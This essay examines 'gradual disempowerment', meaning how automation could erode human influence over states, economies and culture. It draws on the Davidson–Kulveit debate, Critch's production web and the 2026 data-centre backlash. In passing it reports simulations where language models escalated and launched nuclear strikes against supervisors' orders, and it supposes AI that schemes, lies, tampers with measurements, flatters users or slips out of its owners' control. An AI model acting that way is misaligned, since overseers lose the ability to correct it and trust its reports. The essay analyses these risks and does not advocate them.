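A government can't safely mistreat the people its soldiers come from, and the soldiers may disobey. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. Thousands of armed police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting, but local commanders held them back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Refusal protects people only if enough soldiers refuse. In Beijing that spring, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters, but the Communist Party replaced him, and other soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more.

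Automation would reduce the number of people whose refusal could stop an order. If a plan needs ten officers and each has a 20% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten agree is about 11%. With three officers, it is 51%. The real odds would differ because officers influence one another. A ruler can also choose three people for their loyalty much more easily than 10,000.

Some of the power to refuse may pass to the people who make and maintain the machines. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense pressed Anthropic to lift its ban on using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI soon announced an agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. A company's refusal can evidently cause a government some trouble, but a government with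 several suppliers can replace the company, much as the Communist Party replaced General Xu.

Armed forces already use AI to find targets and advise commanders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a 2022 US strategy called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, in which AI sorts and analyses information so that commanders can decide faster. One of its five priorities is to connect the system to nuclear command. Practice may lag behind these plans, since in 2025 the US Government Accountability Office was still recommending a framework to measure the project's progress. Contractors also sell software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes the steps for finding and attacking a target. US policy on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but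 it doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

People still take part in most decisions in war, but their approval may mean very little. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, citing six intelligence officers, that army software called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. An officer has little influence over a decision made that quickly. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined every target independently.

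### Officials who can bend a rule

Suppose a rule stops a man's unemployment benefit when he misses an appointment. A clerk who learns that he was in hospital with his daughter can excuse him, but another clerk might excuse only people she likes or people who bribe her. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to prefer AI to human officials partly because it could apply rules consistently, would take no bribes and would not build a following of its own. Many citizens would prefer it for the same reasons. Losing the clerks' discretion would become serious if the rule itself were cruel, because no official could soften it.

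Australia's Robodebt scheme had this effect with software far simpler than AI. From 2016 it spread a person's annual income evenly over every fortnight. A student who had worked all summer and claimed benefits in winter therefore seemed to have earned money while claiming. Staff had previously checked such cases with employers, but now claimants had to disprove the debt themselves. The government demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. In November 2019 it conceded in court that it had no legal basis for a debt calculated this way, and it later repaid the money.

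Robodebt is also evidence against the idea that people have influence only while the state needs their work. Many of the claimants were unemployed or earned very little, so they had almost no economic leverage. They won because human lawyers took their cases, human journalists publicised them and human judges could rule against the government, though it took about three years.

In more recent systems, an official usually makes the final decision. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has used machine learning to flag possible fraud among people who ask for an advance on their benefits, and staff then review the flagged cases. London's police use cameras that compare passing faces with a list of wanted people. An officer decides whether to stop someone after a match, and the force reported 962 arrests from these operations in the year to September 2025. But staff see only the people the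 software flags, so nobody reviews the cases where it misses a fraudster or a wanted person.

In September 2025, Albania named an AI system called Diella as its minister for public procurement, to reduce corruption in government contracts. The prime minister remained legally responsible for Diella. He could presumably overrule it, but he would then have to justify rejecting the decision of a system he had praised as incorruptible.

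### Laws that nobody can follow

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed a law about stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a new office that would use AI to draft laws and suggest changes to existing ones, which it said could make lawmaking up to 70% faster. People still vote on or approve these laws. Similarly, China's highest court said in 2022 that AI may assist judges but may not decide cases in their place.

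Kulveit and colleagues worry that if politicians also asked AI which laws to pass and what existing ones meant, AI could write laws that suited other machines and that people couldn't understand. A building code might have 200,000 conditions, which software could check in a second. A woman who wanted to add a bedroom could ask her own AI what the code required, but neither she nor the legislators who passed it could tell whether the answer was right.

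Most people already can't follow the law without help, and AI could explain it to a tenant who can't afford a lawyer. Davidson sees nothing wrong with politicians relying on AI for legislation if the AI is well aligned. But today a client who doubts her lawyer can ask another lawyer to check, and a judge has to give reasons that lawyers can criticise. If the law became too complicated for any person to check, people could discover a mistake only with the help of another AI, which they would then have to trust. Whether anyone independent of the government's software understands a law therefore matters more than how many citizens do.

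### The fear of being slower

Governments may automate decisions even if they would rather not. A missile can reach a ship before its crew has time to discuss it, so the US Navy has used Phalanx guns since 1980. Once the crew has switched them to automatic, the guns can detect and shoot at missiles without further orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure to automate defence planning, economic policy and diplomacy, where people have usually had months to decide.

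They could be right, because slow decisions do more harm as everything around them speeds up. A country might need six years to develop a new drone and six months for officials and legislators to review it. A rival that uses AI to finish the review in one month would take 73 months instead of 78, which hardly matters. But if AI also cuts development to six months in both countries, the first country needs 12 months for each new model and its rival needs seven. After seven years the first country has produced seven generations of drones and the rival 12, so the same six-month review would now seem to endanger the country.

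Making decisions quickly can also be dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes experiments from 2024 in which five language models played national leaders in simulated conflicts. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and with most of the models, rare runs ended in violent or even nuclear attacks. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found that some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. These were simulations with models that are now old, so they can't show how current systems would behave in a real crisis. But a government that starts a nuclear war by mistake gains nothing by deciding quickly, and the US and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Competition is therefore likely to remove people first from decisions where delay is a serious disadvantage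 and a single mistake would not be catastrophic.

### Could rulers lose power too?

Davidson accepts that a state which no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to serve them. He expects power to concentrate among officials, executives and owners of capital. If AI does what it is told, he finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who lead the main governments and AI companies could lose power as well, because honest AI advisers would warn them and they would have strong reason to listen.

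Kulveit replied that formal power doesn't always bring real power, as in his example of the British king and the tax office. He thinks the head of a large state often serves it more than controls it. If the US government's AI systems served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If the systems served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, which citizens and the rest of the state would resist. Davidson asked why the people in office wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people.

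The reader who objected that British kings lost their power through violence also cited the American Revolution and the beheading of Louis XVI. On this account, the equivalent would be AI systems seizing some countries by force and the others then surrendering.

British history partly supports both views. The revolution against James II in 1688–89 left Parliament in control of taxes and the army, but his successor William III still vetoed laws and chose his own ministers. The monarch lost these remaining powers slowly. George I stopped regularly attending cabinet meetings around 1717, and no monarch has vetoed a law since 1708. In 1834 William IV replaced the government with one he preferred, but it lost an election, couldn't get its measures through Parliament, and resigned within months. No British monarch has dismissed a government since.

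So the British monarchs' formal powers did become nominal over more than a century without another successful revolt, but only after force had settled who controlled the money and the troops. The monarchs also lost power to politicians who wanted it for themselves. An AI system with no ambitions of its own would not be that kind of rival, which is a point in Davidson's favour.

But a ruler can lose power even without a rival if nobody can carry out his orders. Another commenter noted that even medieval kings, who in theory could command anything, relied on lords who might refuse. William IV had the legal right to dismiss his ministers, but he couldn't find others who could govern. A future minister might have the legal right to switch off the software that pays a country's pensions, but she would probably leave it on if her department no longer had staff who could pay them without it.

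## How a loss in one system spreads, and what pushes back

A minister who can't switch off her department's software might still get help from outside the government. Newspapers can expose the problem, and businesses can threaten to leave the country. Governments in turn break up monopolies, and customers boycott companies that offend them. If the economy, culture and the state check one another in this way, people who lose influence over one could use the other two to win it back.

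Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that healthy systems will repair failing ones. One system can harm another as easily as help it, so a company can use its money to weaken the regulator that is supposed to restrain it. Repairing one system also tends to make people depend more on another. And the incentive to replace people with AI acts on companies, media and governments at the same time, so there may be no healthy system left to repair the others.

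### How cigarette companies held off regulation

In December 1953 the heads of the main American cigarette companies met in New York. Researchers had just produced tumours in mice by painting their skin with cigarette tar. The companies used their profits to influence what people believed about the danger. They hired a public relations firm, promised in hundreds of newspapers to investigate, and spent decades paying for research that helped to keep the question open.

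The companies also influenced the law. In 1965 Congress required a mild health warning on cigarette packets, but for several years the same act barred regulators from requiring warnings in advertisements. The companies then told juries that smokers knew the risk and had chosen to take it. Jurors tended to agree, and for more than 40 years after the Plaza meeting the companies paid no damages to any smoker. Their profits had helped to pay for the favourable beliefs and laws that protected those profits.

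*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes loops of this kind, in which a threat weakens the ability to respond to it. In the paper's example, a criminal gang takes over a city by intimidating witnesses, corrupting the police and building a reputation that frightens opponents into silence, and each success makes the next one easier.

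The tobacco companies' loop eventually broke. In 1994 newspapers published leaked documents showing that a company lawyer had called nicotine addictive in 1963, and Mississippi sued the companies for the cost of treating sick smokers. Other states followed. The companies couldn't easily blame the taxpayers, who had paid the hospital bills without choosing to smoke. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to accept limits on advertising. In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco.

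So culture and the state did correct the economy, but almost half a century after the mouse experiments, and after millions of smokers had died. The states also had a strong reason to fight this one industry, because its product was costing them money. A government that saves money by using AI has less reason to fight the companies that sell it, though a government that loses wage taxes to foreign AI companies might have plenty.

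### When a loss fades and when it grows

A small model shows what the disagreement depends on. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose people have lost some influence over each of the three systems, measured in points. In each period a system keeps a fraction a of its own loss, because people repair the rest, and takes on a fraction b of the loss in each of the other two:

next loss = a × own loss + b × (sum of the other two losses)

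If all three systems start with the same loss, each period multiplies it by a + 2b. In the table, each system starts with a loss of 10 points, and a = 0.7, so a system left alone would repair 30% of its loss per period.

| b | Multiplier per period | Loss in each system after ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.15 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 25.9 |

A small increase in b, from 0.1 to 0.2, turns a loss that fades into one that grows. If b is negative, a loss in one system prompts people to strengthen their hold on the others, as when workers who lose their jobs vote for stricter regulation.

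The model also shows how observers could miss a growing loss. Suppose b is 0.2 and only the economy starts with a loss, of 10 points. After two periods, culture and the state have lost 3.2 points each, and the total loss has risen to 12.1. But the economy's own loss has fallen to 5.7, so an economist might conclude that it was recovering. The economy's loss starts to grow again in the fourth period, and after ten periods each system has lost about 8.6 points.

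So far the loss has come from a single shock. If competition to use AI also adds 3 points of new loss to every system in every period, the loss no longer disappears, even when the links are weak. It settles at 30 points when b is 0.1 and at 6 points when b is −0.1.

The dispute is therefore about the size and sign of the links, and nobody has measured either. The links may also change over time, as they did with tobacco, but the model keeps them fixed.

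Some later work assumes that every link makes matters worse. *Memetic Capture* (2026) starts with bad culture, which produces bad politics, then bad economic regulation, then faster adoption of AI, which harms culture further. But a loss can still fade as it travels around such a loop. If each of the four steps passed on half of the loss, a 10-point loss would return as about 0.6 points. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) imagines governments around 2049 that rush from one visible emergency to the next and overlook the slow decline of people's part in the economy. People still vote, but their representatives approve whatever the software recommends. This plausibly explains why governments might respond too late, but it leaves the public almost no role.

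### Repairs that create new dependence

Suppose a bookkeeper who earned $40,000 a year loses her job to software, and the government taxes AI companies to pay her the same amount. If the government later cuts that payment, she has nowhere else to go, whereas she could have looked for another employer if hers had cut her pay. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such repairs shift the burden. In the model, the payment reduces the loss in the economy but makes people's income more sensitive to any loss of influence over the state.

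Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, the governor vetoed about half the money for it, and each person received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year. In 2018, voters elected a new governor who had promised to restore the full dividend, but legislators kept paying less than the old formula required. Alaskans had some influence over the payment, but not enough to secure the amount they had come to expect.

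The states sued the tobacco industry to protect the public, but the settlement made them dependent on its payments, so they needed it to stay in business. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal against a verdict, and the company warned that it might be unable to make its next settlement payment. Attorneys general from more than 30 states asked for a smaller bond.

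Depending on the state for income is not always worse than depending on an employer. A worker in a one-factory town also has a single source of income, and she can't vote on who runs the factory. Well-designed public payments might be harder to cut. But a bookkeeper who lives on public money needs her vote to count for more than it did when she could also earn a wage.

### Jedlička's critique

The strongest challenge to the idea that losses reinforce one another came in August 2026 from Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that Kulveit and colleagues, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh in her account of accumulating risks, include only feedback that makes things worse and treat people as onlookers while technology determines what happens. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a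 door but people decide whether to walk through it.

People respond to what they believe about a technology, which may differ from what it does. If depositors think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, Jedlička notes that when a company lays off its staff, the political effect depends on what the public blames. Workers may turn against AI even if a bad business decision caused the layoffs.

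Beliefs can then lead to organised conflict. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička admits that such revolts often had little lasting effect, but he thinks workers threatened by AI may be better placed to organise because many are highly skilled. He imagines two hostile blocs, one of people whose living depends on the AI industry and one of people who have lost work or independence because of it. People could also split over AI in their private lives, with some growing attached to AI companions and defending them, and others resenting machines that told them what to do.

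He also expects AI to spread unevenly. The European Union has stronger labour protections than the United States, and China's government tightly controls companies and public debate. This makes it less likely that people will lose influence everywhere at once, and a country that kept more human control could show others that it was possible.

His term "social singularity" refers to an abrupt social change that people bring about because they expect a technological one. If predictions of gradual disempowerment convinced enough people that AI was about to make them powerless, they might prevent that from happening.

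*Gradual Disempowerment* devotes much more attention to how losses spread than to how people fight them, as Jedlička says. But he somewhat overstates how passive it makes people seem, since it allows for intervention and for societies developing resistance to harmful ideas. His own account gives good reasons to expect conflict but, as he acknowledges, doesn't specify when each mechanism would be decisive, so it gives little reason to expect people to win.

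### The backlash of 2025 and 2026

American voters have since provided some evidence. Much of their anger concerned data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. According to Fortune (2025), the issue resonated in the November 2025 elections, though no exit polls had yet shown whether it decided anyone's vote. The following April, residents of Festus, Missouri, voted out every incumbent on their city council, largely because the council had approved a $6 billion data centre. Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) also reports that someone fired more than a dozen bullets at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a different data centre.

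By the midterm elections of November 2026, more than 500 local governments had approved bans or pauses on data centres, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). Voters then passed 40 of the 41 ballot measures restricting them. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after promising to halt data centre construction until the state passed a law on its effects. Curi (2026), in *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake*, reports that Texas was due to supply 41% of new American data centre capacity in 2028, and that nearly two-thirds of the new capacity planned nationwide for that year could face delays.

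Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting the industry's Republican allies in Texas (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*), but Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

It is less clear that people were voting to keep their influence over society. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. An NBC News exit poll found that 56% of voters considered data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* lists the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy as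 bigger concerns.

People did distrust AI itself, though. By election day two-thirds of voters thought it would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). They may have found it easier to act on that distrust when there was a building to oppose. Voters don't get a referendum on whether an insurance company lets software settle its claims, and a town that bans data centres can't stop local employers from using AI hosted elsewhere. Analysts cited in Kanchwala's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* (2026) expect tighter rules to delay projects or move them.

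### Whether people could still push back later

The backlash is good evidence against any account in which people do nothing, and it suggests that at least one link in the model is sometimes negative. Kulveit and colleagues can accept this, but they expect intervention to become harder as institutions need people less, and elections held in 2026 can't test that prediction.

Some resistance works only when the people resisting are needed. Jedlička points to the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which won limits on the use of AI. The studios had to bargain because they couldn't get usable scripts without writers. Voters in Festus didn't need that kind of leverage to remove their council, which supports the view that elections could protect people even after their work has lost its value.

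Elections still cost money, and AI companies have a lot of it. Leading the Future, a political group that wants light regulation and whose donors include OpenAI's president, spent $8 million helping to defeat Alex Bores in a congressional primary. Bores had written New York's AI safety law. He lost even though a rival group, Public First, spent $15 million supporting him. Public First's backers also included an AI company, Anthropic, and one of its founders. If AI profits grow while wages shrink, both sides of such contests may come to depend on the industry's money.

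The industry also has an advantage when it only needs to prevent a new law. As NDTV Profit explains, a federal law must pass both houses of Congress and avoid a presidential veto, so opponents have several chances to stop or weaken it. Companies can keep replacing staff in the meantime. Uneven adoption may not last either if cautious countries fall behind their rivals, unless those rivals agree to hold back too.

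Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupted them, and that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power. People who rebelled while the government still relied on human soldiers might win, as the East Germans did in 1989, but people who were just as angry might achieve nothing if they rebelled 20 years later.

Texas had a small version of this problem before the election. Its governor, Greg Abbott, promised to stop issuing new permits for data centres, but an automated system kept approving some. The advocacy group Public Citizen noticed, and the state shut the system down. Pushing back worked because people outside the government could check what the software was doing, and officials could still turn it off.

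## Whether AI that follows instructions would prevent the loss

The Texas permit system did nothing to stop officials from shutting it down. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if advanced AI were always that obedient and did what its developers and users wanted. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls this loss the baseline scenario even if researchers align AI with its user and developer. He expects people to keep giving AI more power voluntarily, and thinks they would be unlikely to survive for long once it controlled the future. Davidson thinks aligned AI would remove most of the danger, but not the risk that a few people end up ruling the rest.

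### Davidson's dilemma

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that the most convincing scenarios either depend on misaligned AI or end in power concentration, in which a small group gains control while most people lose it. Researchers already study both dangers, so he treats gradual disempowerment as a useful way to think about them, but not as an important risk of its own.

1. Either AI serves the people who control it and tells them the truth, or it doesn't.
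2. If it doesn't, misaligned AI is a crucial cause of whatever goes wrong.
3. If it does, the people who run the main governments and AI companies will learn of any threat to their own power, and will have both the means and the motive to stop it.
4. Those leaders will therefore keep their power, even if everyone else loses theirs.

This is a large concession, because a bus driver who has lost her job, and whose vote no longer matters, gains little if a few hundred people still run the country. But the loss could be less permanent if those few hundred keep their power, since they might later decide to share it, whereas people who had all lost control would have to take it back from machines.

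Whether gradual disempowerment requires misaligned AI depends largely on what "misaligned" means. Kulveit replied that the convincing versions don't require misalignment if an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He agreed that they do require it if an aligned AI must carry out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. For example, an AI running a chain of betting shops might legally raise profits by finding customers who can't stop gambling. That is what its developer wants, but probably not what humanity would want on reflection. Davidson answered that he worries much less about cases in which AI meets the weaker standard than about AI that seeks power.

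Classifying each case as either misalignment or power concentration can also hide how several causes work together. A commenter under Davidson's notes wrote that even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic if people were still economically indispensable. If the harm a flawed AI does depends on whether the economy still needs people, calling the result a misalignment catastrophe leaves out part of the cause.

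Davidson also said he had not heard of a version of gradual disempowerment without misalignment or power concentration that was about as plausible as a takeover by power-seeking AI or an AI-enabled coup. One of the 2025 paper's co-authors objected that a risk only has to be plausible enough to be worth considering, and Davidson qualified his wording.

### Drift and coups

Power can gradually become concentrated without anyone trying to seize it. Suppose three companies sell software that replaces most office workers. Wages fall, the companies' owners grow richer, and political parties come to rely on the owners' donations. After 20 years a few thousand people make most of the important decisions, although every step was legal and nobody planned the outcome. An AI-enabled coup, by contrast, would be deliberate. A general might order drones to surround parliament, and the drones would obey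 where soldiers might have refused.

Davidson finds this kind of drift much more convincing than the idea that all people would lose power. He thinks elites could let markets, competition and cultural change continue until everyone else lost their influence. But he considers coups more worrying, because they would leave power in even fewer hands.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies AI's risks to society partly by whether anyone intends harm, which is also the main difference between a coup and drift. According to *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), this classification leaves out how many people take part in causing a catastrophe and doesn't explicitly consider the death of all humans.

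Intent affects which safeguards would work. A government might prevent a coup by testing whether its military AI would obey an unlawful order, but the test would not prevent drift, in which every order is lawful. Drift leaves more time to respond than a coup does, and more people in power who might disagree with one another. But drift could also make a coup easier, since a general needs fewer accomplices once software has replaced most of the officials who could have refused to help.

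### The demand for a concrete story

One commenter under the paper's online announcement asked for a simple caricature, believable at each step, of how every human could lose. The story had to end with AI systems spreading through space and pursuing values that no human endorsed while the remaining people slowly starved, not with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians in charge. The commenter couldn't see how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, or why, with everyone going hungry, no politician would win an election by promising to stop building gold statues for AI gods.

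Under Davidson's notes, a defender of the argument compared it to predicting that a chess master will beat you, which you can do without knowing the moves. But that prediction rests on thousands of games that chess masters have won against weaker players. Nobody has seen a civilisation hand its work to machines, so a believable account of how humans would lose influence would matter much more here than knowing the moves does in chess.

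The commenter under the announcement also named three conditions that would make the paper's story look much less likely. One of the paper's authors replied to each and noted that the other authors might not agree.

The most important condition was that AI not lie egregiously or tamper with measurements against its creators' wishes. The commenter gave perhaps a 20% chance that AI able to replace people would secretly scheme against them, and perhaps a 10% chance that it would lie seriously without scheming. Together, these figures imply a chance of more than one in four that the condition fails. The paper's author thought people could probably meet the condition, but that meeting it wouldn't guarantee that they kept their influence. Companies can do great harm by pursuing a goal ruthlessly without telling outright lies, and they can mislead people with technically true statements.

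Another condition was that AI shouldn't gain strong rights, especially property rights, before people are fairly confident that it shares human values. The author agreed that the law would probably withhold such rights, but expected competition to give AI similar powers in practice. The author thought this condition would fail before the others. A third person in the discussion suggested that an AI wouldn't need legal rights if a willing human lent it a bank account and signed its contracts. That human could still close the account, at least until closing it meant losing too much.

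The commenter also assumed that there would be no global war with a decent chance of destroying humanity. The author agreed, but replied that fear of war alone might lead countries to make dangerous decisions.

The author could imagine serious disempowerment even if none of these conditions fully broke down. A chief executive who notices that her company is doing harm to keep up with its rivals can close the department responsible, but the rivals will carry on. The commenter still didn't see why this would ruin everyone, because companies that compete fiercely today usually make their shareholders richer, and a shareholder who wanted to spend the profits on art could do so.

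### The production web

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published on 31 March 2021, had already described a scenario in which everyone loses. The scenario begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do almost all of their work, including settling disputes among staff. Companies that don't use it fall behind.

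Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another, and with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls this network the production web. Eventually it needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years most of its members have replaced all their human workers, who receive very generous retirement packages.

People benefit at first because the companies sell them plentiful goods at very low prices. But human-run banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies and leave auditors with little to examine. Competition law offers no remedy because it is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the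 companies' facilities and can't shut them down. The companies then no longer need to appease anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to live.

Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. He retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and then with banks that automate themselves instead of being left behind. In the bank version, governments demand detailed reports from companies, but countries with looser rules attract more business and grow faster, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down one company's AI wouldn't be enough, because competition would lead another company to take the same step toward automation.

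The weakest step in the argument is the claim that companies would stop serving their owners. A commenter asked why a company whose AI was aligned with its shareholders would try to maximise production at all. If food and oxygen were running out, its AI could put as much effort into securing them as into building factories. It could also explain to the board what was happening.

Critch answered that the board would already have told the AI to move faster and consult the board less, because rival boards had done the same. The AI would obey that instruction but make many trade-offs that the board regretted. He added that alignment is a matter of degree and that small errors can multiply. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself 10,000 times leaves only about 0.37, and a million times leaves practically nothing. Errors would build up like this only if they didn't cancel out and nobody corrected them.

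When the commenter said that the companies sounded misaligned, Critch preferred "imperfectly aligned" but was happy to accept "misaligned". By Davidson's reasoning, the production web is therefore a story about misaligned AI. It shows how competition could make small flaws disastrous, but it doesn't show how everyone could lose if AI served its owners faithfully.

The two also disagreed about how much a company would sacrifice by continuing to serve people. Researchers call what is given up to make AI safe or obedient the alignment tax. If the tax is high, companies that stop consulting their owners will outgrow those that keep consulting them, but if it is tiny, careful companies can survive. The commenter thought preserving human values would require giving up very little. Critch agreed about the long run, but feared that companies with no aim except growth could win early, before people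 had agreed on how to restrain them.

### Flattering advisers and convenient beliefs

Davidson also tried to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI developers, and hundreds of other companies adapting the developers' systems for customers. In this scenario, the AI doesn't seek power but isn't fully aligned. Anyone who wants to compete has to use AI systems that divert more than 99% of what they produce to the AI's own purposes and return a tiny benefit to their owners. People adopt beliefs that make this acceptable, such as that AI deserves its share or that nobody should worry about what happens in 20 years.

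He then asked whether something similar could happen even if researchers had solved alignment. In this scenario, developers know how to make truthful AI, but customers prefer AI that flatters them, their actions and their political side. Governments want AI that justifies their competition with other countries. A company that sells flattering AI may not want to admit this even internally, so its own staff and owners also lack truthful advice. When disaster approaches, no AI that people trust warns them. The few people who seek the truth control less than 1% of the world's wealth, and others take their warnings as personal attacks.

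The customer in this story gets what she asked for, and the developer gets her money. The AI therefore meets a weak standard of alignment, although it doesn't serve her long-term interests. The story answers Davidson's dilemma better than the production web does, at least for anyone who accepts that standard.

Its weakest step is that the company's own leaders lose access to honest AI. Davidson points out that a company can sell a flattering product and keep a truthful version for itself. Similarly, a cigarette company's executives can read accurate research on cancer. Davidson adds that AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, which may make it truthful elsewhere too. An engineer soon finds out if an AI has misjudged the strength of a bridge. But nobody can quickly check a forecast about who will hold power in 30 years, and people have the strongest reasons to prefer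 a comfortable answer to that question. One of the paper's co-authors pointed out that political leaders regularly appoint bad advisers even when better ones are available.

Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but didn't think it posed a large threat. The scenario is also most plausible if people survive. They could stay comfortable while AI used most of the world's resources for things no human valued, and their beliefs might stop them from seeing this as a loss. It is much harder to believe that they would keep those beliefs while starving.

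Another co-author suggested a shorter story that involves no deception. A ruler accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for then letting an AI take over her domain and do as it pleases. Rivals who refuse such bargains fall behind, which pressures them to accept too. But if alignment were solved, the ruler could leave her domain to an AI that would carry on her wishes. She would choose the bargain instead only if the aligned AI were much less competitive, so this story also depends on a high alignment tax.

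### Who gives the instructions

Kulveit's main reply to Davidson was that an institution's AI would serve the institution's interests, not those of the people nominally in charge of it. A passage quoted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* similarly suggests that AI developers partly delude themselves about how much control they have, and even about who "we" are when they speak of aligning AI with us.

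An AI system's principal is the person or body whose wishes it is built to serve. It can be hard to identify the principal. Suppose a ministry uses AI to pay disability benefits, which by law must reach claimants within five days, and the minister tells it to delay all payments until after an election so that the budget looks healthier. The AI delays the payments if its principal is the minister, but pays on time if its principal is the ministry as the law defines it. In this case, people are better off if the AI serves the institution rather than the person who heads it.

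The institution might also have interests that no law gave it. The same AI could learn that the ministry's budget grows when the rules are complicated, and then recommend more complicated rules every year, without anyone disobeying an order. People still have influence if the AI's behaviour would change after voters elected a parliament that passed a law requiring simpler rules. The minister's ability to give the AI orders on an ordinary day is much weaker evidence of that influence. Britain's king lost that kind of personal control long ago, while voters gained influence over the government that acts in his name.

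In a listed company, the principal could be the chief executive, the board, the shareholders or the share price. One commenter under Critch's post noted that raising the value of shares is not the same as benefiting their owners. Suppose a woman's pension fund holds shares in a chemical company that pollutes her drinking water. An AI that raises the share price makes her slightly richer and harms her health. She may also own shares in a competitor that the AI drives out of business. The AI can be perfectly loyal to the company and still leave its owners worse off. Each owns too little of the company to easily change the AI's instructions. Kulveit's reply is most convincing in this case.

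This argument is less convincing in a household, where no large institution stands between people and the AI. But even there, an assistant may have to serve several parties. Suppose a man asks the assistant he shares with his wife whether to spend their savings on a boat. He wants encouragement, she would want it to mention their mortgage, and the company that runs it may earn more if he enjoys the conversation and comes back. The assistant can't follow everyone's wishes when they conflict, and the company decides in advance how it will choose among them. The couple can switch to another assistant, but that helps only if a better one exists and they can recognise it.

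Kulveit's argument shows that the person at the top of an institution doesn't automatically control its AI, but someone else still might. To show that all people lose influence, the argument also has to explain why elected representatives, shareholders and courts would all fail to change the institution's goals.

### Whether AI could stay half-aligned

The production web and Davidson's story about AI that takes more than 99% for itself both require AI that is good enough for people to rely on but flawed enough to fail them. AI models in 2026 follow most ordinary instructions but don't reliably stay within the limits their developers set. Davidson doubts that advanced AI would stay this way for long, because companies could have millions of AI systems, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person, work on alignment for years while human influence declined.

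He expects one of two outcomes. If the AI is aligned well enough to make real progress, its successors will be better aligned and make further progress. If it is misaligned badly enough to sabotage the work, the danger becomes an ordinary takeover by power-seeking AI. He also considers AI that neither tries to help nor sabotages anything, and thinks people would probably notice the problem and try to fix it.

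An invented example shows how AI could get stuck in between. Suppose each new generation of AI fixes 30% of the known kinds of flaw, but takes on more complicated work that introduces 15 new ones. A system that starts with 200 kinds of flaw improves at first, and one that starts with ten gets worse, but both approach 50, where each generation fixes as many as it adds. If better alignment raised the share fixed to 90%, as Davidson's argument suggests it might, the number would settle at about 17. Whether that was safe would depend on how serious the remaining flaws were.

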